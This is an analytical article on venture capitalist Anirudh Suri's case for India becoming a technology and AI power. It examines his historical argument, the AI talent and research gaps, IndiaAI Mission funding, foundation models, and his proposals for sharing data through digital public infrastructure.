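# Anirudh Suri's case for India's strategy as a technology and AI power

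## Why does Suri think India must build technology and not only use it?

Anirudh Suri is an Indian venture capitalist who writes about technology and geopolitics. He argues that a country which only uses technology, or supplies engineers to the people who own it, will end up poorer and weaker than a country that owns technology, and that India risks staying in the weaker position. He made this argument in *The Great Tech Game* (2022), a book of history and policy for general readers. He has since applied it to artificial intelligence, most fully in a February 2025 paper for Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

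Suri is a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India and managing partner of India Internet Fund, which invests in technology and operates in India and the United States. His Carnegie Endowment profile, *Anirudh Suri*, lists earlier work for the Indian government, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing. He hosts *The Great Tech Game Podcast*, which reached its 54th episode in May 2026. He also hosted an interview series, *AI Futures*, in partnership with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology for the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Guests on these programmes, who include the director of IIT Madras and a former US deputy national security adviser, express their own views.

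Two of these roles give Suri an interest in the subject. He invests in technology firms, so he stands to gain if India puts more money and policy behind them. He has also worked with the ministry behind the IndiaAI Mission, the five-year AI programme the government approved in March 2024, and he assesses that policy in his writing. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to read him more carefully when he recommends support for start-ups or praises a government scheme.

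### The four games

The book's title plays on the Great Game, the nineteenth-century contest between Britain and Russia over Central Asia. Suri extends the phrase to most of human history. He described four such games at a discussion in New Delhi in April 2022, which Carnegie Endowment's *Book Talk* (2022) summarises.

The first of Suri's four games was agricultural. Societies that grew more food than they ate could support people who did not farm, and so became more complex. Next came the trading game, whose winners controlled choke points, the places through which other people's goods had to pass. The industrial and colonial game followed and made the western European powers dominant. Suri's Deccan Herald essay *Destiny in a microchip* describes how European trading companies first established monopolies, then took economic and political control, and then sent the wealth home. The present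 game is technology. Each game influenced the next, and Suri finds traces of all four within an hour of central Delhi, in the wheat fields of the Gangetic plain, the old pottery town of Khurja, the factories of Ghaziabad and the offices of Gurgaon.

In Suri's account, the winners all held something everyone else needed. Readers who summarised *The Great Tech Game* (2022) on Goodreads say its historical part dwells on surpluses, intermediaries, monopolies and entrepôts, the ports and cities that live by handling other people's trade.

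Suri names five components of success in today's technology competition: talent, capital, technology, strategy and policy. In a StratNews Global interview, *India Must Be Early In Tech Innovation Waves Like BioTech, ClimateTech*, he said India has plenty of talent and capital but lacks the other three.

The list is less helpful than it looks because it includes technology as a cause of technological success, which is close to circular. The substance has to come from strategy and policy, meaning what a government should do to turn engineers and money into technology that Indians own.

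### A market, a back office and a colony

Suri thinks India has little reason to boast, as it often does, of being the world's second- or third-largest smartphone internet market. India was Britain's largest colony, the "jewel in the crown" of the empire, and he complains in the Deccan Herald essay that it now takes pride in being the technology companies' jewel in the crown. A country needs internet users to have a digital economy, but having them does not make it a digital power. Drawing on a World Economic Forum report, he says success depends on who owns the infrastructure, technologies, code and data. He thinks Indians should ask who can cut off a region's access, and who takes most of the value, before they consider the number of smartphone users.

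Suri's second target is the outsourcing industry. Indian IT firms write and maintain software for foreign clients, and much of their advantage comes from engineers who cost less than those in the client's country. Suri calls this labour arbitrage. In passages that appear in 5 Dariya News' *India must become a tech nation, not just a talent nation* (2022), he argues that it "will not suffice" and that India also needs "technology arbitrage", earning from unique technology that Indians own. A firm that sells engineers' hours must hire more engineers to earn more, and the client usually keeps the software, whereas a firm that owns a product can sell the same code repeatedly at little extra cost.

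India has about a hundred unicorns, private companies worth more than a billion dollars, but Suri told StratNews Global that their combined bank balances would not match those of a single large American technology firm. Cash is only a rough guide to who owns important technology, and the comparison is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that India has a lot of capital. Perhaps he means that India has enough money to start companies but too little to fund long-term research, though he does not say so there.

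All three complaints rest on the idea of digital colonialism, in which a country supplies data and users while foreign firms own the technology and take most of the value. Suri compares collecting data to seizing land. Colonisers claimed territory by declaring it unoccupied, under the doctrine of *terra nullius*, and on this view technology firms likewise treat the data people generate as free to take.

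People in India still make this comparison. Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) reported in October that Vivek Raghavan, whose company builds AI models in India, had made it. He repeated it in November in Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), saying that colonial India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth, and that India today exports data and imports intelligence. These are Raghavan's words, not Suri's, and Raghavan has a commercial interest because his company sells an Indian alternative.

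The colonial analogy works best on the narrower question of who earns the profit and who could withdraw the service. In other respects it is weaker. Cotton leaves the country when someone sells it, but data can be copied, so a foreign firm's use of Indian data does not by itself stop an Indian firm from using the same data. Users also get a service in return, often a free one, and no technology company governs India as the East India Company once governed Bengal. Suri accepts part of this. He says digital colonialism is not inevitable, because states like India now have agency, legal tools and a memory of colonial rule.

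His other grounds for hope are weaker. He suggests that rivalry among the big technology firms might push some of them to renounce extractive relationships, that social movements against inequality might take up the cause, and that blockchain might support fairer ways of managing data. But the European trading companies were rivals too, and that did not help India. Government action is the only item on his list that India controls.

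Sarvam's plan to use foreign models shows how hard it is to say when a country has escaped dependence. The goal is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data or infrastructure a country controls, but people disagree about how many of these it must control. In November 2026 Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, discussed the company's plan to run open-weight models, some of them Chinese, for its customers. Anyone can download such models and run them on their own machines. Sarvam had received preferential access to AI chips from the government, and critics asked whether it should build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call that a fair question but give more weight to the problem of a policy that selects champions without creating an industry around them. No one abroad can switch off a Chinese model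 that runs on a server in India, but the skill needed to make the next one is still in China.

### What Suri would have India do

The book's main recommendation is to build a well-funded culture of research in basic science and engineering, so that Indian firms come to own core intellectual property in many sectors. Suri expects this to take "several years or a couple of decades". He thinks India should make calculated bets and aim to join the "Circle of Five" in several strategic technologies, by which he presumably means the handful of countries that lead each field.

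Around this he sets a good many other measures, which 5 Dariya News reports at length:

- Technology and data should raise productivity in every sector, with agriculture, education and healthcare as possible Indian specialities.
- IT firms should move to higher-value services, software products and the deeper layers of software, and manufacturers should make more use of software.
- India should create "digital entrepots" on the model of Singapore or Estonia, with rules that attract talent and capital.
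- The armed forces should strengthen cyber and space capabilities, and diplomats should help to protect undersea cables, data centres and cloud networks.
- Indians should debate openly which values, such as privacy and openness, technology ought to serve.

He also wants India to enter new fields early, rather than after others already dominate the market. His usual examples are climate technology and biotechnology. In *The Great Tech Game*, Pune International Centre's review of the book, Yash Gupte adds retraining, incentives to keep innovators in the country, and foreign partnerships to secure supply chains.

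Suri proposes many measures but does not rank them in the essay or in these passages, although a government that places calculated bets has to reject most of its options. Most of the measures would also be familiar to policymakers in Delhi. The official priorities listed in ORF America's *India's Tech Strategy* already include semiconductors, AI, quantum computing, space, clean technology and biotechnology, along with better research and education.

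Suri's more distinctive proposal is that India could export its digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which public bodies and private firms can build services. India's version, the India Stack, includes the Aadhaar identity number and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks and apps. Suri compares the India Stack with Apple's iOS or Google's Android because Indian and foreign companies would build applications on top of it. He contrasts this soft, public infrastructure with the cables and other hard infrastructure that China exports.

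At the April 2022 event, Suri spoke on a panel with Rajan Anandan, an investor at Sequoia Capital; Jahnavi Phalkey, a historian of science; and Mohan Kumar, a former ambassador to France. In its summary, the Carnegie Endowment seldom identifies who made which point. The panel suggested that India should stop looking for ways to export the India Stack as a model and instead develop specific applications, which could then find their own markets abroad. This is central to Suri's argument about ownership. A government that gives a payments system away may win goodwill and influence over standards, but the profit goes to whoever builds successful services on top of it, and those firms may not be Indian.

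### Does technology make nations powerful?

Suri's argument rests on the historical claim, and his best-documented example is the telegraph, which he covers in a chapter extract on Scroll.in. Britain dominated the world's cables in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. One British company made between half and two-thirds of them, and British owners had 24 of the roughly 30 cable-laying ships. Britain also controlled essential raw materials, such as the latex for wrapping cables, and encouraged the United States and Germany to lay their lines in and around Britain. Britain benefited from this dominance in August 1914, when it cut Germany's cables a day after declaring war. They stayed out of service until the war ended.

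This is good evidence that the owner of a network has power over those who depend on it. It is much weaker evidence for the claim in the book's subtitle that technology decides the destinies of nations. Britain already ruled India in 1866, when a parliamentary committee warned against sending messages there over lines "in the hands of several foreign governments". The empire gave Britain its reason to want secure cables. Suri partly concedes this when he writes that "geopolitics was also shaping technology". If strong states can afford the best technology, strength and technology will appear together in every century, whichever one causes the other.

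India's own history raises the same difficulty. The Tribune's *‘The Great Tech Game’ for supremacy*, a short review, remarks that India not only missed the industrial game but was one of its victims. The East India Company won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in 1757, before Britain had mechanised its cotton industry. A lack of factories therefore does not explain why India fell to the Company, and that fall may be part of the reason India lacked factories later.

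Building its own technology may not make a country more powerful, and it can alarm its neighbours. Suri's extract contains a partial example. France and Germany disliked depending on British goodwill, so they tried to build and subsidise their own cable networks. By his account, this led to a telegraph arms race that fed mutual suspicion and helped to bring Europe to the brink of war, and Germany lost its Atlantic cables anyway. The United States fared better with the communications network it began to build after watching Germany's isolation, but it was already the world's largest economy.

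Suri's case for India needs only the modest version of his claim, that a foreign owner of something essential can withdraw it or charge a high price for it. That is already a reason to care about strategic autonomy, a country's ability to make its own choices without being coerced through its dependence on others. But the modest version also justifies less. The 1866 committee's remedy was redundancy, more than one line so that no single failure or foreign government could cut off the empire's communications. For India, that might mean several suppliers and a domestic fallback, which in most fields would fall well short of joining a Circle of Five. To justify the larger ambition, Suri has to rely on his economic argument that the owners of technology keep most of the value, and the history of the cables does little to support that argument.

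Speakers on the Carnegie Endowment panel accepted that technology will probably shape geopolitics next, and cited a cyberattack on northern India during the 2020 military standoff with China in Ladakh. But they also stressed that people shape technology, which carries the values of those who make it. They said a society with no strategy for shaping technology will grow fearful of it and make bad policy.

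Reviewers mostly liked *The Great Tech Game* but mostly did not examine its causal claim. Khan (2022), in *Promises and Perils of Digital Transformation*, traced the book to Suri's background in finance and called it a good overview that does not go far into the debates on its subject. Daljeet Singh, a master's student in political science, admired the book but found its explanation of how technologies such as blockchain and generative AI work thin (Singh, 2025). He added that critics might find Suri too optimistic about state-led strategy, given how democracies make policy and how hard established businesses resist change.

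The last objection is the strongest. Suri has called on more groups to act since 2022. The standfirst of his February 2025 cover story, as given on Open's *Anirudh Suri* page, asks states and the private sector to play a bigger role. But the 2022 panel named limited attention to research as one of India's main weaknesses, and the government lists better research among its own aims. Nearly everyone already agrees that India should strengthen its research, and it still has not done so, so another recommendation is unlikely to change that.

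## What does Suri say India lacks in AI talent and research?

Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, argues that the Indian government has secured computing power for AI but neglected much of what would make it useful. The IndiaAI Mission covers seven elements of what he calls the AI stack: computing, data, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications. By February 2025, in his view, the government had acted on only two fronts, by arranging a supply of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and to some extent by supporting models for Indian languages. He says talent, data and research had received too little attention and money.

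He accepts that computing power, or compute, came first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China might invade it, so he thinks India was right to secure a supply. But he complains that the rest of the strategy did not follow. According to the notes to a March 2025 podcast, Interpreting India's *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, he asked for equal emphasis on the three neglected elements. According to a harsher policy summary from George Mason University, India had taken few basic steps towards a foundational AI ecosystem until January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that challenged the leading American ones.

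Suri discusses data in a separate part of the paper, where he looks to India's digital public infrastructure for a remedy. Talent and research relate more directly than data to his older argument that Indians should own technology.

### Three tiers of talent

Suri thinks India has a shortage of top-tier AI talent, and that calling the country a talent nation, as its IT industry does, obscures this. India has one of the world's largest pools of science and engineering graduates, but he says most of its AI workers are in the lowest of three tiers. The top tier consists of people doing cutting-edge AI research, the middle tier of application developers and experts in particular fields, and the low tier of project managers and implementers, who fit existing AI tools into a company's work.

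Suri adapts the scheme from a US government commission, which put "implementers" in the middle tier, so the line between the lower two tiers is blurred. This matters little to his argument, which is about the top tier. Indians already form the second-largest community of developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and he expects them to outnumber Americans there by 2028, but few of them do research.

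Rajan Anandan, the investor who appeared with Suri on the 2022 panel, estimated the size of the shortage at the February 2026 summit. Outlook Business' *India Needs 10,000–15,000 Top Tier AI Researchers to Win the Race* reports his figures of around 3,000 leading AI researchers in the United States, about 2,300 in Britain and barely 200 in India. He thinks India would win with 10,000 to 15,000. The gap is probably real, but the numbers are odd, because Britain would have about three-quarters as many leading researchers as the United States, and India would need more than three times the American total to win.

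Emigration explains part of the shortage. Promising students take a first degree in India, go to the United States or Europe for graduate study and then work there. Suri sees some improvement in data from a talent tracker by MacroPolo, an American think tank. In 2019 nearly all Indian AI researchers left, but by 2022 almost 20% stayed. He concludes that India can keep its top researchers, though with difficulty.

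Two years of data is not much evidence for that conclusion, and a percentage doesn't show how many people stayed. The rise also came before the IndiaAI Mission and Suri's proposed remedies, so something else caused it. Suri doesn't identify the cause, which a government would need to know to raise the figure further.

Two professors in India blame the conditions for research. In The Straits Times' *India rapidly rising as a major player in tech innovation* (2025), Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, says fundamental research is risky because it may lead nowhere. Another professor, Narayanan, says "Indians are not lacking at all, but India is". If they are right, better pay alone will not bring many people home.

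Suri wants India to choose 25 to 30 universities to train top researchers, and to invest heavily in four to six research centres with internationally competitive salaries, first-rate equipment and suitable incentives. These centres would bring back Indian scientists now in the United States or Europe. His model is the AI laboratory that Facebook opened in Paris about a decade earlier. He would also offer visas to scientists and engineers from Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. He would ask 25 to 30 technology companies to train workers on the same scale as Microsoft, which has promised to teach AI skills to 10 million people over five years.

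He does not explain where these targets come from or what they would cost. Meanwhile, the government has spread its effort widely. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government has approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states and territories and started 22 of them. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that it has also set up 27 data and AI laboratories, which teach introductory courses in smaller cities. This will produce more people who can use AI, but it is close to the opposite of choosing four to six centres and funding them well.

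### Jobs in IT services

Suri also warns that AI could cause structural unemployment, meaning lasting job losses because employers no longer need certain kinds of work. He says India is short of jobs, while Western countries are short of workers, so India must use AI to make its workers more productive rather than replace them. He expects many engineering graduates to lose out to AI in basic coding unless their training improves. He recommends retraining and hopes Indians will fill a worldwide shortage of AI professionals, as they once did in software.

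Helping workers is hard to separate from replacing them in an industry that sells engineers' hours. If AI lets one engineer do the work of two, the client needs fewer hours, and the IT firm earns less unless it finds more work or sells something else. Suri's advice also contains a tension. He considers the middle and low tiers easier to expand, because IT firms will train people for them anyway, but he thinks AI threatens basic coding.

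There are signs that the problem has arrived. A headline published in October alongside Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) said that AI was reducing entry-level technology jobs as graduates looked for work. A headline can't show how many jobs have been lost, or how much of the loss is due to AI rather than weak demand.

Suri discussed the services industry in March 2026 on Grand Tamasha, a Carnegie Endowment podcast about India. According to the published description, Grand Tamasha's *India's AI Moment?* (2026), AI could either boost or seriously disrupt India's services-led growth. The description also lists Indian language models and the country's scientific talent among the topics, but gives none of Suri's conclusions. It refers listeners to his 2025 paper and two newspaper columns for further reading.

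### Research spending and output

India spends about 0.6% of its GDP on all research and development, which Suri contrasts with 3 to 4% in countries that focus on innovation. Industry contributes only 36.4% of that spending in India, compared with roughly 70% in the United States in 2020. Suri has no exact figure for AI research but thinks India is probably even further behind there.

The research output figures in Suri's *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* are older than they look, because they come from a March 2021 report, cited in the endnotes, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications in 2010–2019, eighth for its share of AI patents in 2002–2019, and fifteenth for citations. Only 16% of its AI papers from 2010–2019 had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten countries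 that published most.

Suri reads the drop from fourth to eighth as a sign of low quality, but patents are a weak measure of quality because people can patent unimportant inventions. He concedes that high costs, weak protection and slow courts may discourage Indian applicants. Indian law also does not allow patents on computer programs as such. The patent count starts eight years before the publication count, and including those earlier years may lower India's rank because its AI research grew quickly in the later ones.

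Citations and foreign co-authors are better evidence, and they also suggest that Indian research has had limited influence. But these figures all predate ChatGPT. In the paper's more recent data, India gained on the United States, but not on China, in the number of AI papers published between 2014 and 2024.

Suri wants IT services companies and conglomerates to pay for more research, either in their own laboratories or in university research parks. He would like 15 to 20 partnerships between companies and research institutions, modeled on Nokia's 6G laboratory, which works with the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. He also wants research parks to be free to raise money and turn their findings into businesses. Because money is short, he would begin with fields in which India has an advantage or a particular need, such as drug design, cancer screening and crop management.

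Suri's most promising idea concerns the Indian offices of multinational companies. More than 1,700 of these "global capability centres" employed over 1.9 million people in the 2024 financial year, and they earned $36 billion from engineering research and development. India's R&D spending, at 0.6% of a GDP of about $3.6 trillion, was about $22 billion. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since engineering R&D includes a good deal of routine product work. Still, many of the skilled people Suri wants are already in India, working on technology that foreign companies own.

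Suri would encourage multinationals' staff in India to leave, raise money and start companies. Venture capitalists like him would gain from this, but multinationals might stop placing their best work in India if the government helped their staff to leave.

### Where the money goes

Suri supports his claim about neglect with the IndiaAI Mission's budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). He counts about Rs 4,500 crore (43%) for compute, Rs 2,000 crore (19%) for start-ups and Rs 990 crore (10%) for three research centres. Each centre would receive Rs 330 crore over five years, or Rs 66 crore a year, which he puts at roughly $7 million.

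But the Rs 990 crore is not part of the Mission. The Ministry of Education's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI* (2024) traces the centres to the 2023–24 budget, which came before the Mission, and lists their funding separately. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a parliamentary answer, gives the official breakdown of the Mission's funding.

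| Part of the IndiaAI Mission | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Indian-built models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (courses and fellowships) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

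The Mission gives nothing to the three centres, which strengthens Suri's complaint. But it sets aside Rs 1,971 crore for an Innovation Centre to develop Indian models, which he leaves out when he equates research with the three centres. FutureSkills also pays for fellowships, including some for doctoral students, so the government has done more than add courses. Compute is still the largest item by far, and the yearly sum for each research centre is correct.

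At the present Rs 66 crore a year per centre, Suri's plan for six centres might cost Rs 396 crore a year. He considers that level of funding inadequate but doesn't name a better one. At ten times that level, the centres would cost Rs 3,960 crore a year, nearly twice the average yearly outlay of the whole Mission.

The government has also budgeted much less than it approved. It cut the Mission's 2024–25 budget from Rs 552 crore to Rs 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. Angel One's *Union Budget 2026* reports that the government then cut the 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. The revised figures and the latest budget add up to Rs 1,973 crore, or 19% of the five-year total, with two years left. Suri's paper concentrates on how the government divides the money, but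 dividing it better would achieve little if the government never provided most of it.

The supply of chips, by contrast, has grown far beyond the plan. The cabinet approved 10,000 or more GPUs in March 2024, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. Business Standard reports that by October 2026 companies had supplied more than 38,000 under the IndiaAI Mission, and the government was seeking another 10,000, which it expected to take the total above 50,000.

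Users have not kept up with the supply of GPUs. A senior official said there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad, and in the latest round it will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders. Price is not obviously the obstacle, since each GPU cost about Rs 115 an hour on average, well below rates elsewhere.

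By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI. All 38,000 GPUs running together would provide that many hours in about ten days. The total may exclude the companies building large models, which the government lists separately, so actual use could be much higher.

The idle chips are the best evidence since 2025 for Suri's view that compute was not the main gap. They also count against another part of his paper, which lists a lack of advanced computing among the obstacles to Indian research. But they don't prove that the main gap is a shortage of researchers. Start-ups may have too few customers to need the chips, or approval may be slow. In February 2026 Anandan was still saying that access to 2,000 GPUs would help serious researchers, which suggests that some people who could use the chips were not getting them.

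### Should India build its own foundation models?

Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Some Indian policymakers think the country should focus on using them and let others pay to build them. In April 2025 Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government think tank NITI Aayog, advised India to use open-source technology while other countries spend billions on proprietary models, according to Outlook Business' *India Should Embrace Open-Source AI Models*. In November 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he wanted India to become the world's capital of AI applications, in fields such as farming, health and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

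The case for adopting first is partly about cost. A foundation model is expensive to train and a better one soon replaces it, while a hospital or a farmers' advice service can switch to the new model and keep the rest of its system. India also has plenty of people who can build applications but few who can do the research.

Suri accepts that Indian start-ups can't yet compete on equal terms in foundation models, but he expects research, talent and data to lead to useful applications. He would keep the government's "AI for All" policy, which aims to spread the benefits of AI, and add a policy of competing with the leaders. He largely agrees with Kant on open source. In *Learning from DeepSeek, honing India's AI strategy*, Suri (2025) argues that open-source AI will help Indian start-ups compete, while closed systems will deepen India's dependence on foreign ones.

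The two sides disagree mainly about whether using other people's models well is enough. iSPIRT, a think tank for India's software-product industry, says it is not, and calls for publicly funded research before products reach the market. An essay on nadh.in (2025) argues that people will use AI whether or not the government has a strategy, and that sovereignty depends on a society having enough skilled people to cope with whatever comes next.

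A country needs people who understand models well enough to test, alter and replace them, even if it never trains the best one. This is a better argument for Suri's talent policy than his own appeal to the AI race. It justifies paying for researchers, but it doesn't settle whether India should also pay for a series of national models.

Suri's main example of success is DeepSeek, whose R1 model he credits in large part to China's support for talent and research. But China had other advantages too. Suri says it had been planning since 2017 and had more than sixty AI technology parks by 2018, and that one province was planning a $16 billion AI fund. One case is not enough to tell which of these factors mattered most, or whether India could get the same result by copying only some of them.

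India has begun to build its own foundation models. The government has chosen 20 proposals, and the developers will keep the intellectual property, ANI reports. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It trained both on subsidised compute and released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to Carnegie India (2026). BharatGen has launched models that work in several Indian languages, and other companies have produced speech and video models.

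These releases show that Indian teams can train sizeable models, which was less clear when Suri wrote, but not how good those models are. The government's answer in parliament, as ANI reports it, gives the number of models and projects but not test results or the number of scientists who have returned from abroad.

Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in September 2026 that its systems handled 400 million requests a day from other companies' software, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). Sarvam had recently raised $300 million to $350 million, including about $234 million from HCLTech, one of the large IT services firms that Suri wanted to see paying for AI research. HCLTech's investment is roughly twice what the government budgeted for the IndiaAI Mission in 2026–27.

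## How would Suri use digital public infrastructure to supply data for AI?

Suri thinks India could share data for AI much as it shares a payments network, with common rules that let many businesses use one system. His model is UPI, which handled 16.58 billion payments worth about $280 billion in October 2024, according to Nigam (2025) in *Amid Global AI Race, India's Potential to Master the Art of Data*.

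### How UPI works

Suppose a customer buys vegetables from a seller who uses a different bank. She scans the seller's code with a payment app of her choice and enters a PIN. The app sends her instruction to a central switch run by the National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by banks. Her bank then takes the money from her account, and the seller's bank adds it to the seller's account. The banks and apps may compete, but they follow the same rules, so neither person needs to know which bank or app the other uses. The customer can also change apps and keep her bank account.

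India's digital public infrastructure (DPI) lets a new company offer a payments app without first building a network, and Suri wants the same arrangement for data. Entrepreneurs would build on a digital commons, a shared stock of data, and a few large firms would no longer keep most data to themselves. Data exchange is meant to be the third part of India's DPI, after identity and payments, but Nigam considers it underdeveloped.

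### Plenty of data, but little of it available

India generates nearly 20% of the world's data, according to an essay in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues. Suri complains that Indian start-ups and researchers can't access it. Google, Meta and other foreign platforms hold much of it and may refuse to share, and buying data from brokers is expensive. Jio, Flipkart, PhonePe and other companies operating in India also hold large amounts. Government departments keep records of port traffic and road tolls in separate systems, often in poor condition. Text and speech data are scarce in nearly all Indian languages, so Sarvam has had to train on computer-generated synthetic data.

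Suri counts Flipkart and PhonePe among India's technology firms, but Walmart, an American company, bought control of both in 2018. Walmart therefore already controls some of the data he hopes Indian firms will share.

Suri doubts that a single government platform can solve the problem. When he wrote, the IndiaAI Mission was preparing one similar to Hugging Face, a privately run repository of datasets and models. He expected its collection to be incomplete and poorly labelled. He would add several marketplaces, like those that Amazon and Snowflake run in the United States, for data that doesn't identify anyone. He also wants data exchanges with rules on consent and privacy.

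Government departments would open their records on farming, health, transport and trade. A national chief data officer would find the useful datasets and get ministries to keep them complete and up to date. But India has had an open-data policy since 2012, and Nigam says the datasets on the government's portal are rarely useful for training AI because their formats and quality vary so much. Suri knows about these faults and wants pressure from the top to correct them. He doesn't explain what a chief data officer could do to a ministry that withholds its data, and the post might achieve little without some power over budgets.

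For language data, Suri would digitise and transcribe old newspapers and radio and television programmes, and find ways to use the speech and messages that pass through telecom networks. He also supports Bhashini, the government's translation programme, which collects text and speech in Indian languages and builds models from them.

These proposals have conflicting aims. Suri wants Indian data to give Indian models an advantage over foreign ones, but he also wants to put it in a commons, and Google can download an open dataset as easily as a start-up in Pune can. He says the big firms can already take Indian-language text that is online, but he doesn't say whether they should have access to the new exchanges. Open data would still help India, because a small firm gains more from it than a giant that already has plenty, but the advantage wouldn't be exclusive to Indian firms.

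### A start-up looking for Konkani speech

A start-up in Goa might want a few thousand hours of everyday speech in Konkani, the state's main language, to build a voice assistant for farmers.

Suri suggests that data collection might begin with the telephone network. Telecom companies carry conversations in Konkani all day but don't normally record them, so they would have to start, and both people on each call would have to agree. Suri mentions "necessary regulatory guardrails" but not paying the callers, and few people would let a company record their private calls for free.

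Old radio programmes look more promising. The broadcaster has the tapes, and the start-up would need a licence from it and perhaps from writers and performers. The broadcaster would receive the fee, and most of the people speaking on the tapes would probably get nothing. The fee may also rise, because India is considering whether to make AI developers pay publishers for training material, according to Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026). Suri's proposal would help here, since a small company can't afford to digitise and transcribe decades of tape by itself.

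Newsreaders speak Konkani differently from farmers. In her essay on language in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt cites research in Africa on digitised language that came largely from laws and government documents. Native speakers found it alien in everyday use. She wants local centres where speakers, teachers and linguists record how people talk, with long-term, paid work for the speakers.

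The start-up's remaining option is to ask people to speak. Bhashini did this for languages with no digital data, according to its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). Its workers took pictures into the field, and people described them aloud and translated what they had said. State governments now run their own campaigns with Bhashini, some paid and some unpaid, including one in Goa for Konkani. The speakers know they are being recorded and can refuse.

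Suri thinks archives would be easier to scale up than this kind of crowdsourcing, and for Hindi or Tamil he may be right. For everyday speech in a smaller language, crowdsourcing is more likely to work, because a marketplace would help the start-up find existing recordings but can't supply speech that nobody has recorded.

### Can consent cover AI training?

Sharing training data is harder than sending payments. A payment carries out one person's instruction and is over when the money arrives, whereas organisations can reuse data indefinitely, a difference Nigam also stresses. Banks have a good reason to join UPI, because their customers want to pay people at other banks, but a food-delivery company has no such reason to put its order records in an exchange, since they help it predict demand and would help its rivals do the same.

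The technology industry resisted an earlier push to share non-personal data, and the dispute remains unresolved, according to Legacy IAS's *Govt. launches AI Kosha repository of data to build models and tools*. Suri calls for suitable regulation and "market-based approaches" but doesn't say whether the government should compel firms to share their data or pay them for it. This is the main gap in his plan, because common rules like UPI's won't bring in companies that prefer to stay out.

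India already has a consent-based system for sharing financial data. A loan applicant can send her bank records to the lender through a licensed intermediary, called an account aggregator, which cannot read them. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) compares account aggregators with the consent managers allowed under India's new data protection rules. People will be able to use consent managers to give, review and withdraw permission to use their data in other fields.

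A loan applicant knows who will see her records and why, but a company that wants to train a model needs permission from a great many people, perhaps before it knows everything the model will do. If one of them later withdraws permission, the company can delete her records, but it can't easily remove what the model has learned from them.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) ties consent to a stated purpose and lets people withdraw it. But the Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. It also exempts research and statistics that meet official standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. The Goan start-up might claim the research exemption, but it is doubtful that a commercial voice assistant would qualify.

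Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer interviewed in Singh and Narendran's *Data, AI, and the Laws Trying to Keep Up* (2026), says the law has many exemptions and allows data use on legal grounds other than consent. He therefore rejects the common view that it relies too heavily on consent, and is more worried about weak enforcement.

So far there is hardly any enforcement to assess. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that Indian companies with a net worth of at least Rs 2 crore have been able to apply to become consent managers since November 2026. The Data Protection Board, which receives the applications, still had no chairperson or members on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026) reports that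 the Act's main duties and penalties begin only on 13 May 2027. Suri praised the Act in 2025 as a step towards better data governance, but an exchange that opened today would have no working regulator.

Suri would limit his marketplaces to data that identifies no one, because most of these rules don't apply to such data. That could work for toll records, but it is much harder with speech, since a voice can identify the speaker and disguising it removes some of what a speech model needs to learn.

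### How far India has got

The government opened its dataset platform, AIKosh, in March 2025 with about 300 datasets. By 2 August 2026 it had 13,970 datasets and 329 models, according to Sachdeva's *Accessing AI Data*. It also had 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads.

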